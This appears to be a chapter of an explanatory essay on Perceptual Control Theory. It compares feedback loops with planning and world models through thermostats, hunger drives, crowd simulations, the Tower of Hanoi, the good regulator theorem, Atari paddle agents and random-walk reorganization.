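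This improves on a stack of simple loops, but the student is now comparing options by their predicted results. Her estimate of the hours needed is a small world model, and she searches through two candidates when she chooses the larger product. Feedback can still guide the work once she has chosen.

### When two loops share one quantity

The essay and the problem set compete for time, but the student can finish one and then do the other. Some goals conflict more directly because they require different values of the same variable. Powers's account of such conflicts, which *Behavior* quotes at length, includes one of his most specific predictions about human motivation.

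Suppose a heater runs whenever a room is below 24 degrees, and a cooler runs whenever it is above 18. Each has a gain of 100 and can change the temperature by at most 10 degrees. If it is 20 degrees outside, both machines run at full power, their effects cancel, and the room stays at 20. If the outside temperature rises to 23, the room also warms to 23, and neither machine's output changes because both are still at their limits.

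When it is 28 degrees outside, the room gets close to the heater's reference, so the heater reduces its output and the cooler holds the room at 23.9 degrees. When it is 14 degrees outside, the cooler reduces its output and the room stays at 18.1 degrees. The pair therefore controls the temperature only near the two references. Powers called the range between them a dead zone.

The dead zone occurs because the machines have limited power. If their power were unlimited, the room would settle near 21 degrees and resist changes in the weather even better than with one machine, although each machine would produce a 300-degree change to cancel the other. Conflict between loops therefore always wastes effort, but it causes a loss of control only when the loops reach their output limits.

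Powers gives the human example of a man who wants to be nice but also strong and self-sufficient. He drifts somewhere between the two. If someone coaxes him into friendliness, he starts to feel manipulated and says something cutting. If someone treats him unfairly, he begins to defend himself, then feels remorse and softens his response with an apologetic giggle. He reacts only when circumstances push him towards one extreme, and the reaction takes him back to the middle.

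More willpower won't help him, because the other side would counteract any output it added to one side. PCT therapists try to direct the person's attention to the higher goal that set both references, so that reorganization can change them. *The Take Control Course* describes a client torn between a reckless "child self" and a dutiful "parent self", who might come to see that each suits different situations. In Watkins's example, someone who wants to always tell the truth and never upset people may find a way to do both by thinking about what being considerate requires.

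Many studies have found that people with more conflict between their goals also have more psychological problems. That fits the theory, but also almost any other theory in which conflict is unpleasant. To test for the dead zone, a study would have to check whether a person lets small changes pass in the middle of the range but resists similar changes near either end.

### Hunger, thirst and votes

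If we swap the two settings, so that the heater runs below 18 degrees and the cooler above 24, the temperature still drifts freely between them, but now both machines are off. *The Mind in the Wheel* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2025) describes hunger and satiety this way. Hunger keeps people from eating too little, satiety keeps them from eating too much, and in a healthy person the two set points are far enough apart that they rarely conflict.

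Slime Mold Time Mold are pseudonymous bloggers whose book revived the idea that the mind consists of feedback loops. They told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it grew out of an earlier book on obesity, which had made them think about set points. They propose that each bodily and social need has its own loop, or "governor", and that emotions are the loops' errors. In their account, thirst is the error in a loop that controls the concentration of the blood.

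A person has many needs but only one body, so something has to decide which need to act on. In PCT, a higher loop would do this by setting the references of lower loops. Slime Mold Time Mold instead propose a selector that adds up votes. Each loop votes for actions that would reduce its error and against those that would increase it, and it gets more votes when its error is larger. An action wins only if it has a minimum number of votes and a clear lead over its rivals. They admit that the details are speculative. Curiosity is an exception in their scheme because satisfying it often produces more of it. They treat it as a special drive towards actions whose results are hard to predict.

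Slime Mold Time Mold also reject the idea that the brain gives each action a single value. In their example, a mouse lives in a cage with a blue lever that cools it and a red lever that warms it. The cage is too hot at first, so the mouse learns that blue is good and red is bad. When the cage later becomes too cold, these values are useless. They conclude that each loop must keep its own record of how the levers affect its error.

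The argument against giving each lever one fixed value is good, but it applies to few theories of learning. The formula borrowed from Q-learning, a standard method, already lets an action's value depend on the situation, which could include the mouse's temperature. And if the selector adds up votes for each action and picks the largest total, that total is a single value for the action. Separate records would still be useful, because a thirsty animal could give more weight to its record for water without relearning anything.

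In *Re SMTM*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that people have innate drives and that feedback control is important, but he thinks this account makes the loops too tidy. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that helps produce hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects pain tolerance and heat production as well as the motivation to eat. Byrnes calls this feedback control but finds no clear set point, comparator or error signal in it. In a July 2026 addition, he points to research on "settling points", levels at which opposing influences happen to balance, as a lake's level settles where inflow equals outflow.

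This objection is stronger against PCT's wiring diagram than against its account of behaviour. If a circuit's output is a − bp, where p is the perceptual signal, the circuit behaves like a loop with gain b and reference a/b, although no neuron carries the reference. A higher system could change the reference by changing a. But PCT claims that brains contain reference signals and comparators, and Byrnes's evidence counts against that claim for hunger.

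Byrnes also disagrees about how drives affect voluntary action. He thinks they contribute to a reward signal that trains a value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan will turn out to be, and that people act on these estimates. For example, when someone is slightly hungry but stays at home, Slime Mold Time Mold say the votes for going out fell below the minimum. Byrnes says the person compared going out with watching television and preferred television.

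Byrnes cites research associated with the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who argued that hunger doesn't directly determine how much an animal values a food as a goal. The animal first has to learn what the food is like when it is hungry. This is evidence against drives that trigger particular actions from birth, but not against loops that learn which actions reduce their error, since they would need the same experience. Byrnes adds that people learn many things that serve no particular drive, such as how to spell. That suggests a shared store of knowledge, but separate loops could also draw on one.

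### Declining a drink

Byrnes's best example is that he sometimes doesn't drink water now so that he won't need the toilet later. His bladder is comfortable at that moment, so a plain feedback loop controlling it would have no error and would do nothing.

Suppose a thirsty woman is about to take a two-hour coach journey with no toilet on board. Her thirst is an error of 2. A large glass of water would remove it but would produce a bladder error of 6 an hour later. Thirst is the only error she has now, so plain feedback loops would make her drink. The bladder loop would begin to act halfway through the journey, when she would have no toilet to use.

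Slime Mold Time Mold had already offered an answer, suggesting that votes may depend on the predicted change in each error. This would explain why someone who feels no pain still won't touch an electric fence. Drinking then gets 2 votes for and 6 against, so the woman declines. Byrnes acknowledges that he may have misunderstood this part of their theory. Slime Mold Time Mold also use prediction to explain worry, describing a student who repeatedly panics about finding a job that she can't yet apply for.

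This answer works, but it requires the loops to have a world model and a way to evaluate actions before taking them. The woman thinks of drinking, predicts how it will affect each need and compares that with not drinking, which is a short search. Slime Mold Time Mold are unsure how a loop would learn to make these predictions while its own error is zero. They ask whether someone who warms up by a campfire on a freezing day also learns to avoid campfires in summer.

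The best answer within PCT is that the woman controls something in the present that stands in for her later discomfort, as the fielder controls optical acceleration instead of waiting to see whether he has missed. After a few miserable journeys, she may have learned to keep the amount she drinks before travelling below a limit. A higher loop for travelling comfortably lowers the limit when she has a coach to catch, and an error appears as soon as she reaches for a large glass, without her having to predict anything at that moment. It is harder to explain how she acquired the habit, because reorganization by random changes would have to connect her misery on the coach with a glass of water she drank an hour earlier.

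Habits also can't explain how people respond to news. If the driver announces that the coach's toilet has just broken, a passenger who has never been in this situation can put down her bottle at once. Her perceptual function can't supply the forecast, as it can for the fielder who predicts the landing point, because her forecast depends on what she does next. If she doesn't drink, there is no future error to perceive. She has to imagine drinking and work out the consequences. Powers's imagination connection would only return the result she had asked for, that she is no longer thirsty.

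Byrnes's theory explains the broken toilet case better, because the passenger's world model can combine the new fact with what she already knows, and her value function has learned that a full bladder is unpleasant. An experimenter could compare the theories by telling travellers something they had never encountered and seeing whether they drank less that first time. If they did, the limit on drinking could not be a habit learned from earlier journeys, though it might become one on later trips.

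## Going round obstacles and solving puzzles

The passenger who puts down her bottle accepts a small error now to avoid a larger one later. Romeo does the same when he walks round the wall to reach Juliet. According to PCT, layered feedback loops produce such detours. Powers tried out this idea in simulations of people who had to get past one another.

### Crowds that form rings and lanes

In 1992 Powers and the sociologists Clark McPhail and Charles Tucker published simulations of people moving in public gatherings. They used Powers's program CROWD, which gives each simulated person up to six loops. Two loops seek a destination, two follow another person and two avoid collisions (Powers 1989, *CROWD*). In each pair, one loop controls proximity by changing the person's speed, and the other controls direction by turning. Proximity falls with the square of the distance, like the area of an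 object's image in the eye.

To avoid collisions, a person separately adds up the proximity of everything on the left and everything on the right, giving most weight to what lies ahead. The person steers according to the difference between the two sums and slows down according to their total. These loops do nothing until proximity exceeds its reference value. The loops for following someone work in both directions, so a follower who gets too close backs off and one who falls behind catches up.

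Suppose a dozen people all try to stay the same distance from a speaker while avoiding each other. Avoiding each other spreads them out, so they form a ring, although nobody has a ring as a reference value. Tucker, Schweingruber and McPhail (1999), in *Simulating arcs and rings in gatherings*, found that rings of separate individuals were too symmetrical to look real. Simulating people in pairs produced an arc, which was still unlike real gatherings. The shapes became more lifelike when other simulated people disturbed them.

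Real crowds form patterns too. In experiments by William Warren's team, a group of four people walked head-on into a group of ten, and the walkers sorted themselves into lanes that lasted even after they had passed each other (Brown University, 2012). In *Visual model of locomotion reproduces lanes and stripes in crossing human crowds*, Veprek, Feldmann and Warren (2025) obtained such patterns from a model of how each walker uses vision.

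A group can be orderly without anyone planning the order. A ring of people is an easy case for feedback, because each person only has to reduce the errors they have at the moment. Crossing a field full of people is harder, because avoiding someone usually means turning away from the destination. The loop for avoiding people then conflicts with the loop for reaching the destination, and the outcome depends on their gains. Powers recommended a gain of about 200 for turning away from obstacles and only 18 for turning towards the destination. If the destination loop is too strong, the person walks into people.

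Someone heading straight for an obstacle has equal proximity on both sides, so they have no reason to turn either way. Powers solved this by adding a little random variation to the perceived direction. People can also get stuck if they stop beside an obstacle, because they can't turn without moving.

Powers had first tried something closer to planning. In the original program, described in *Logical and sub-logical analysis* (Powers, 1993), each simulated person scanned a map of their surroundings, divided into 60 directions, for gaps near the direction of the goal. The program became very slow with 10 or 15 people moving, and a gap could close before anyone reached it. When he removed the map and left only the control loops, the simulated people still found their way through crowds and even got back out of dead ends. Observers tended to say that a simulated person was looking for the way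 out, although the person could not perceive dead ends or openings.

### A U-shaped wall

Powers gave no figures for how often his simulated people escaped from dead ends, and there is reason to doubt that they always would. His obstacles were other people, and avoidance was much stronger than the pull of the destination, so a person in a small pocket could turn right round and leave before the destination loop turned them back. But in a pocket much larger than the range of the avoidance loops, they should turn back towards the goal while still inside.

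The problem is easier to see with a simpler agent, which moves around the grid below one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at A3 and its goal is F3, on the far side of a U-shaped wall. The number in each open square is how many moves it takes to reach the goal from there by the shortest open path.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
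| 2 | 8 | wall | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | wall | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | wall | wall | wall | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the agent perceives its straight-line distance from the goal and makes whichever move reduces it. The distance is 5 at A3, 4 at B3 and 3 at C3. From C3, the only open move is back to B3, which would increase the error, so the agent stays at C3 forever. C3 is further from the goal by path than any other square, even though it looks promising by straight-line distance.

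Increasing the gain only makes the agent push harder against the wall. Random moves help a little. To get out over the top, the agent has to go from C3 to A1, which takes four moves in a row that increase its error. If one move in ten is random, this will happen less than once in 10,000 attempts, and much less often in a deeper pocket.

Suppose the agent perceives the number in its square instead. Its reference value is still zero, and it makes whichever move reduces the error. It goes from A3 to A2 or A4, follows the edge of the grid and reaches the goal in 9 moves. If it starts at C3, it leaves the pocket. The rest of the loop is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from the perceptual function, which needs something to supply the numbers.

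One way to find each square's distance from the goal is to search outward from the goal. The search writes 0 on the goal, 1 on every open square next to it, 2 on every unmarked open square next to those, and so on until the grid is full. This requires a map, which is a world model, and it explores possible routes before the agent moves. Everything we would call planning therefore happens before the loop receives its perceptual signal.

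An agent could also learn the numbers from experience, by wandering around the grid many times until it knows roughly how far each square is from the goal. The environment may even make this learning unnecessary. If the goal gives off a smell that spreads round the wall but not through it, an animal can get out of the pocket by moving towards the stronger smell, which requires only an evolved sense of smell and a feedback loop.

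These explanations predict different behaviour when the wall changes. If someone knocks out D3, the shortest path from A3 falls from 9 moves to 5. An agent that searches a map could use the gap as soon as it sees or hears about it. An agent that relies on learned distances would keep going the long way until it relearned them. An agent that follows a smell would have to wait for the smell to drift through the gap.

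### Chaining feedback loops

An agent can also get round the wall with several loops that use only straight-line distance, if each hands over to the next at the right moment.

| Priority | Where the loop heads | Where it is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F3, the goal | Columns E and F |
| 2 | F1 | The rest of row 1 |
| 3 | A1 | The rest of column A and of row 5 |
| 4 | A3 | B3 and C3 |

An agent at C3 starts with the fourth loop, which takes it out of the pocket to A3. The third loop then takes it up to A1, the second takes it along the top row to E1, and the first takes it down to the goal. The trip takes 11 moves, the fewest possible. If someone carries the agent back into the pocket on the way, the fourth loop takes over again without any replanning.

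In 1999 the roboticists Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek used this method with a robot arm that batted a ball with a paddle. The robot had to bat a ball thrown to it past an obstacle and bring it to rest on the other side. No single feedback controller could do this. Each controller worked only from certain positions and speeds of the ball, called its domain. The designers began with the controller that finished the task, then added one whose goal lay inside the first one's domain, and continued backwards until the domains covered the situations they expected. The robot always used the highest-priority controller whose domain contained the ball's current state.

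The arrangement is close to PCT, because each change of controller can work as a change of reference for the loops that move the arm. It is also very robust, since it doesn't matter how the ball got where it is. But choosing the goals, estimating the domains and putting them in order is planning, which the designers did in advance and the robot uses whenever the ball goes off course.

### Three loops that solve a puzzle

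In PCT, the program level would choose which loop to use. Powers thought the logic at this level could be simple because the lower levels had already solved the hard problems. In his example, it is noon and the person is hungry, so the program level selects the hot-dog stand as the destination. The lower loops get the person there without bumping into anyone.

Some problems don't become simple this way, because the hard part is the order of the steps. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard example. Three discs of different sizes are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, so there are 27 arrangements, and the shortest solution takes 7 moves.

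A loop set to maximise the number of discs on peg C would get stuck, as the agent did behind the wall, because the solution requires putting the small disc on C in the first move and taking it off in the third. But a control hierarchy with the right references can solve the puzzle without search.

Each disc has a loop that senses which peg the disc is on. The large disc's reference is always peg C. If a disc is on its reference peg, its loop gives the next smaller disc the same reference. If it isn't, the loop sets the next smaller disc's reference to the third peg, which is neither the larger disc's current peg nor its reference peg. The player then moves the smallest disc that is not on its reference peg. The table lists pegs in the order large, medium, small.

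| Move | Discs are on | References | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | C, B, C | Moves small to C |
| 2 | A, A, C | C, B, C | Moves medium to B |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, B, B | Moves small to B |
| 4 | A, B, B | C, B, B | Moves large to C |
| 5 | C, B, B | C, C, A | Moves small to A |
| 6 | C, B, A | C, C, A | Moves medium to C |
| 7 | C, C, A | C, C, C | Moves small to C |

The loops solve the puzzle without comparing alternative moves or predicting their results, although the behaviour looks very much like planning. The first move, for example, takes the small disc to C so that the medium disc can go to B and the large disc can later go to C. The loops also solve the puzzle by the shortest route from any of the 27 arrangements, so they still succeed if someone moves a disc halfway through, whereas a memorised list of seven moves would fail.

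The three loops fail if we change the rules so that a disc can move only between neighbouring pegs. They can't make even their first move, which would take the small disc from A to C. The shortest solution now takes 26 moves and passes through all 27 arrangements. A player who understands the new rule can work out a solution by trying moves in her head. The loops can't do this, because they contain only the solution to the original puzzle, which someone who understood that puzzle had to build into them.

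### A rule for every situation

Computer scientists have developed this kind of rule into a general method. In *teleo-reactive programs*, which Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, introduced in 1994, a robot has an ordered list of rules and always follows the first one whose condition is true. Here is one for picking up a bar, where the midline is the line that crosses the middle of the bar at right angles:

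1. If you are holding the bar, do nothing.
2. If you are at the middle of the bar and facing it, grab it.
3. If you are on the midline and facing the bar, move forward.
4. If you are on the midline, turn.
5. If you are facing a suitable part of the midline, move forward.
6. Otherwise, turn.

A robot that starts far away turns until it faces the midline, drives to the midline, turns towards the bar, drives up to the bar and grabs it. It checks all the conditions continuously. If someone moves the bar, the robot drops to a lower rule and works back up, and if someone pushes the bar into the right place, it skips ahead.

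Nilsson gives two conditions under which such a program always reaches its goal, provided the robot senses and moves without error. Every action must eventually make the condition of some higher rule true, and at least one rule must apply in every situation. Burridge and his colleagues placed the first condition on their controllers too. The programmer usually meets this condition by working backwards from the goal.

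Nilsson also wrote a program for getting round obstacles. The robot goes straight to its destination if the path is clear. Otherwise it heads for a point to the side of the obstacle, applying the same program to that point. The three-line program relies on a perceptual function to supply a suitable point. This is easy for a single rock. But from C3 on the grid, a point just beyond the top of the wall is no use, because the path to it is also blocked. To supply a useful point, the function would have to solve the original problem by working out that the way to the goal begins by going left.

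Marcel Schoppers had taken the idea further in 1987 with *universal plans*, which specify a reaction for every situation the robot might meet, so it never has to replan. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that there are far too many situations. Each feature of the robot's world that can be true or false doubles the number of possible states. A world with 10 such features has 1,024 states, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 50 has about a thousand million million.

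A rule can cover many states at once. Nilsson's rule for grabbing the bar, for example, applies whatever the weather and wherever the other bars are. Schoppers defended his plans partly on these grounds. But Ginsberg argued that for almost all possible ways of assigning actions to states, no compact set of rules exists.

That is true, but almost all possible assignments are random jumbles that no one would want a robot to follow. It only matters whether the tasks we care about have enough structure to compress. David Chapman made this case in 1989 by building a reactive program that solved one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The Tower of Hanoi compresses extremely well, since ten copies of the same loop cover all 59,049 arrangements of 10 discs.

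Schoppers was right that stored reactions can handle much of a task with a regular structure. Ginsberg's objection still applies to tasks whose structure is unknown or changes often, because someone has to find the compact rules. Nilsson took a middle position. His programs build the part they need at run time instead of preparing for everything in advance. He also designed the format so that automatic planners could write the rules.

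### When imagining becomes planning

PCT's natural candidate for finding new rules is the imagination connection, which feeds a loop's own reference back to it as a perception. An agent at C3 could use this to imagine being at F3. The agent would learn whether it would like being there, but not how to get there, because the connection skips everything in between.

Imagining one step at a time would not reveal the wall to the agent. If it imagines stepping right from C3, the connection returns the perception of having stepped right, so the agent walks through the wall in its imagination. To discover that the wall is in the way, it needs a component that returns what it would really perceive, which is that it is still at C3. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* describes a theory in which the brain builds such components, called emulators, for the things it deals with. An emulator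 is a forward model, like those in theories of fast movement, but the brain can also run it without moving the body.

With an emulator in place of the direct connection, the agent can test a route before taking it, but it still has to decide which routes to test. The shortest route from C3 takes 11 moves, and with four directions at each step, there are about 4 million sequences of that length. If the agent remembers which squares it has already reached in imagination, it has at most 23 open squares to consider. So it also needs a way to generate candidate routes, a memory of those it has tried, and a way to choose between them.

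When all these components are present, running the imagination connection is planning. PCT can accommodate them, since an emulator could replace the direct connection and a program could generate the candidates. But they are the components of search, and the theory's equations for a control loop don't provide them.

We can't tell from behaviour on familiar problems whether an agent is planning, because the three loops for the Tower of Hanoi make the same moves as a perfect planner. They behave differently when the rules change. With an artificial agent, we can also examine its internal workings, as researchers have done with a network that learned to plan in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

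### Whether good control requires a model

In 1993, Powers and Hans Blom, a designer of control systems, discussed in *Closed Loop* whether people need models. Powers approved of Rodney Brooks's advice to avoid obstacles rather than plan trajectories. He thought a system that senses when an obstacle is near doesn't need to know in advance where the obstacles will be. He added that people can't prepare for every circumstance because they live among disturbances they can't predict.

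Blom replied that people use more than perception. A child who has been burned once uses memory to stay away from the stove, and someone who has read about the Chernobyl accident uses knowledge to stay away from Chernobyl. He argued that people build beliefs about the world from their perceptions, and that these beliefs together form a model.

Powers partly answered this by pointing out that an ordinary loop can also keep something at a distance. If a tiger were loose, he said, a sensible person would want to see a very small image of it, because losing sight of it would be unwise. A loop could likewise keep a person's perceived distance from Chernobyl large. But this doesn't explain why the reference distance is large for Chernobyl and not for other towns in Ukraine. No one can see or feel the radiation, so the reference has to come from what the person has read and what they believe radiation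 does.

Blom also asked where the reference comes from when a jumper clears a height for the first time. Powers answered that the jumper already has references for the parts of the jump and combines them in a new way, perhaps by following instructions and imagining what they mean. The first attempt is usually poor, and later ones improve on it. This answer works for high jumping, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it is less reassuring for Blom's example of someone walking close to an abyss, where the feedback from a fall would come too late.

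#### The good regulator theorem

People who think control requires a model often cite a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the response. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator that does this always gives the same response to the same state.

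Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. By "model", they meant only that the regulator's responses are a fixed function of the system's states. The driver on the hilly road meets this condition without a world model, because in the steady state the engine's push is a fixed function of the slope. A regulator that responds the same way to everything can also qualify, if that response gives the steadiest outcome.

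The theorem also applies only to the best possible regulators. An ordinary feedback loop isn't one, because it needs at least a small error to produce any output. The theorem's measure of good regulation is how predictable the outcome is, whether or not anyone wants that outcome, so a heater that kept a room at exactly 45 degrees would count as an excellent regulator.

Later writers often claim more for the theorem than it proves. In *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) say it requires a regulator to contain a good approximation of the system, but the proof doesn't establish anything about what the regulator contains. They do, however, question how far the idea extends to irregular systems, such as a sandpile that grows quietly until it collapses in an avalanche.

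The researcher John Wentworth proposed a stronger version in 2021. His regulator receives information about the system and has to store a summary of it before finding out which task to perform. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the best regulator has to store all the information it received about the system's state, because any detail it threw away might matter.

The LessWrong post *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* illustrates this with an example. Suppose you have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. You can use a balance to test the rocks one at a time and keep the best so far, without learning what any of them weighs. But if you had access to the rocks before you knew the task, you would do better to weigh them all and write down the results. The list would also help you find the lightest rock, or several that add up to a certain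 weight. The post compares such a map to a capital investment, which is worthwhile if you use it for many tasks.

This explains why so many of PCT's successes rely so little on a model. The tracker, the fielder and the robot arm each have one kind of task, which is known in advance.

#### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent is good enough at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, its choices contain an accurate model of its environment. They also gave a procedure for extracting that model.

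Suppose we want to know how likely a sticky door is to open when the agent pushes it. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It will push the door 100 times, and its first action must commit it to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. We repeat this with different values of k.

If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 29 or less, and "at most k" when k is 30 or more. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.3, although we have only watched the agent's choices. We can reconstruct the whole model by asking similar questions about every action in every state. This also works if the agent is only fairly good, because its choices may be wrong near the switch but not where one option is much better than the other. The estimates get more accurate as the goals get longer.

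The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent comes close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to a certain length, including odd ones like betting on a door.

Few real agents meet the last condition, and people don't see the full state of the world. The theorem also doesn't apply to a thermostat or the walking robot, because they have only a few kinds of goal. Richens and colleagues proved separately that agents that aim only for the immediate result of an action need not encode such a model. So the theorem is compatible with PCT's account of simple control, but it counts against the idea that something as flexible as a person could do without any model.

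It does not show that such an agent searches. In the grid, for example, an agent could memorise the table of path distances to F3 and a similar table for each of the other 22 open squares. It could then take the shortest route between any two squares just by moving to lower numbers. Anyone who read its tables could redraw the map, because two squares are next to each other exactly when the distance between them is 1. The agent therefore has a recoverable world model, but it never compares routes.

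It can fail when the world changes. Suppose someone blocks D1, and the agent sets out from A3 for F3 along the top. It gets as far as C1, where its table lists a distance of 5. The only open move is back to B1, where the listed distance is 6, so the agent stops at C1, in a new trap created by outdated distances. To get out, it has to relearn the distances by walking around, or use the map implicit in its tables to search for another way.

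## Paddle games and learned hierarchies

The loops that solved the Tower of Hanoi worked because someone who understood the puzzle had designed them. A hierarchy can also be trained, but the training then has to produce what the designer would have supplied. Researchers have tried both approaches on video games and simulated robots.

### An Atari player without training

In Breakout, an Atari game from the 1970s, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Pong is a simple version of table tennis. Both are standard tests for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from the screen and the score. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes a PCT agent that plays both games without training. *High Performance on Atari Games Using Perceptual Control Architecture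 Without Training* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2022) extends the agent to Video Pinball.

The agent has four loops, and the top one has a reference value of zero.

| Level | What the loop senses | What its error sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Distance between paddle and ball | Desired direction of the paddle |
| 3 | Direction of the paddle | Desired position of the paddle |
| 2 | Position of the paddle | Desired button press, left or right |
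| 1 | Button press | How often the agent presses the button |

Every loop has a gain of 1, which Gulrez and Mansell chose because it required no assumptions about the best values. The next table shows some of the scores they list. DQN, A3C and IQN are deep reinforcement learning agents that trained on 10 million to 200 million frames of play.

| Player | Breakout | Pong | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
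| PCT agent | 862 | 21 | 203,261 |
| DQN | 418.5 | 21 | 42,684 |
| A3C | 551.6 | 11.4 | 331,628 |
| IQN | 734 | 21 | 698,045 |
| Human record | 864 | 21 | 91,862,206 |
| Random play | 2 | −20 | 16,257 |

The PCT agent came within two points of the human record at Breakout. At Video Pinball, it beat DQN but lost to A3C and IQN, and the human record was about 450 times the agent's score.

The table favors the PCT agent by listing its best scores from 500 games. Other agents' figures, such as 418.5 at Breakout, must be averages, because the game awards only whole points. The PCT agent averaged over 400 at Breakout in the first paper, about the same as DQN, and over 800 in the second. The comparison figures also differ between the papers, since IQN's Breakout score is 79 in the first and 734 in the second.

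The agent needed no training because its designers supplied what the other agents had to learn. They cropped the image to the playing area, used standard software to find the ball and paddle, and gave the agent the distance between them. They also set the target distance to zero and connected the errors to the correct buttons. A deep reinforcement learning agent starts with no information about the ball. Gulrez and Mansell say that a designer can choose the loops by analysing the sensors, the controls and the task. This is a sensible way to build a controller, but it doesn't explain how an animal or a machine could acquire one.

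It is also unclear how much the four levels contribute. An agent with a single rule, to move the paddle towards the ball, should play much the same way, and Gulrez and Mansell did not compare their agent with a simpler one.

### Which games suit feedback

Paddle games suit feedback because success depends almost entirely on one quantity the player can always see, the gap between paddle and ball. Each button press changes this gap almost at once. As with a fielder, the error appears well before a miss, so an agent with a fast enough paddle doesn't have to predict how the ball will bounce.

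Speed does matter, though. The agent won every game of Pong when it could choose a new action on each frame. When the game held each action for several frames, the agent won by only 5 or 6 points, as expected from a loop with more delay.

Feedback works less well near the end of Breakout. The game sometimes got stuck with one or two bricks left, presumably because the ball kept repeating a path that missed them. Gulrez and Mansell added noise to the agent's control to break the pattern, and the agent usually lost a life. A skilled player would aim, since the ball's direction depends on where it hits the paddle. A higher loop could aim by setting a distance other than zero, but it would need a prediction or a learned rule to choose the distance that would send the ball to the last brick.

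Feedback of this kind would fail much sooner at Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game. The player has to leave a locked door, climb down, avoid a skull and fetch a key before returning. A loop that reduced the distance to the door would keep the player in front of it. Gulrez and Mansell acknowledge that they have not studied games where rewards are rare.

### Learning like a bacterium

They suggest that reorganization, PCT's own account of learning, could improve their agent's gains and perceptual functions. Reorganization originally made random jumps from one set of parameters to another. Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, recalls that it was hard to see how such jumps could find a solution before the organism died. For 20 years the theory relied on the assumption that they would. The answer came from a 1980 book about the bacterium *E. coli*.

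*E. coli* can't steer. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. But it can sense whether the concentration of food is rising, and if so it swims for longer before the next tumble. It therefore spends more time swimming toward food than away from it.

Powers applied this method to the parameters of a control system. Each parameter keeps changing at its own steady rate while the error falls. If the error rises, the system picks a new set of rates at random. It doesn't restore the parameters' earlier values or identify which change caused the rise.

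Suppose a loop works best with a gain of 6 and a damping of 5, but both start at 2. For simplicity, let its error be the straight-line distance between its current and best settings, which is 5 at the start. Each step moves the settings by a distance of 1. The table shows one possible run.

| Change per step (gain, damping) | Error after each step |
|---|---|
| −0.8, +0.6 | 5.37 |
| +1, 0 | 4.49, 3.69, 3.00, 2.53, 2.41, 2.68 |
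| −0.6, +0.8 | 1.71, 0.80, 0.60 |

The first direction makes things worse, so the system abandons it after one step. The second helps for five steps, until the gain has gone too far. The third brings the settings to a gain of 5.4 and a damping of 5.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, would calculate how the error changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces it fastest. Here that direction is +0.8 for gain and +0.6 for damping, and the error falls to zero in five steps. Random changes took ten steps to get close, which is typical of such a simple case. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) describes a program in which people guide a dot to a target by tapping the space bar, which sends the dot off in a random direction. On average, they reach the target at least half as fast as they would if they could steer.

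Reorganization only has to detect whether one number is rising, whereas gradient descent needs the effect of every parameter on the error. For a limb or a paddle, those effects depend partly on how the world responds, which the learner may not know. Reinforcement learning deals with this by estimating the effects from many attempts.

Random changes become less efficient as the number of parameters grows. *Characterising the learning process in the Vector representation* points out that almost every random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the target direction. With n parameters, the useful part of a random step is typically about 1/√n of its length. That is 71 per cent for two parameters, 7 per cent for 196 and a tenth of one per cent for a million. Powers found the method reasonably fast with up to 50 variables, but modern neural networks have millions or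 billions of parameters.

His largest example has 196 output weights. In a simulated arm, 14 control systems each began by affecting all 14 joint angles, so they constantly disturbed one another. Reorganization adjusted each system's 14 weights until most of the unwanted connections had disappeared and each system controlled its own joint. This worked when the combined error of all 14 systems triggered changes to every system's weights, and slightly faster when each system changed only its own weights in response to its own error.

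The second arrangement also helped with the older problem of how to avoid reorganizing parts of the brain that already work. Powers had once proposed that awareness directs reorganization to where it is needed, but he disliked relying on something he couldn't explain. If each system responds to its own error, nothing has to direct reorganization.

If every small change makes the error worse, the system can get stuck with poor settings, as the agent did behind the U-shaped wall, unless a lucky run of changes gets it out. Powers's 2003 claim that the method is guaranteed to find the best solution eventually is therefore too strong. Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way.

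A bigger limitation is that the arm began with its 14 perceptions and their reference values already in place. Reorganization tuned the connections between existing loops but didn't add a level or determine what to control. Powers proposed, without simulating it, that new levels form from uncommitted neurons when the highest existing level reaches its limits. *Learning* (2021), a chapter of Marken's textbook, still describes the biased random walk as an assumption.

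### Policies that set goals for other policies

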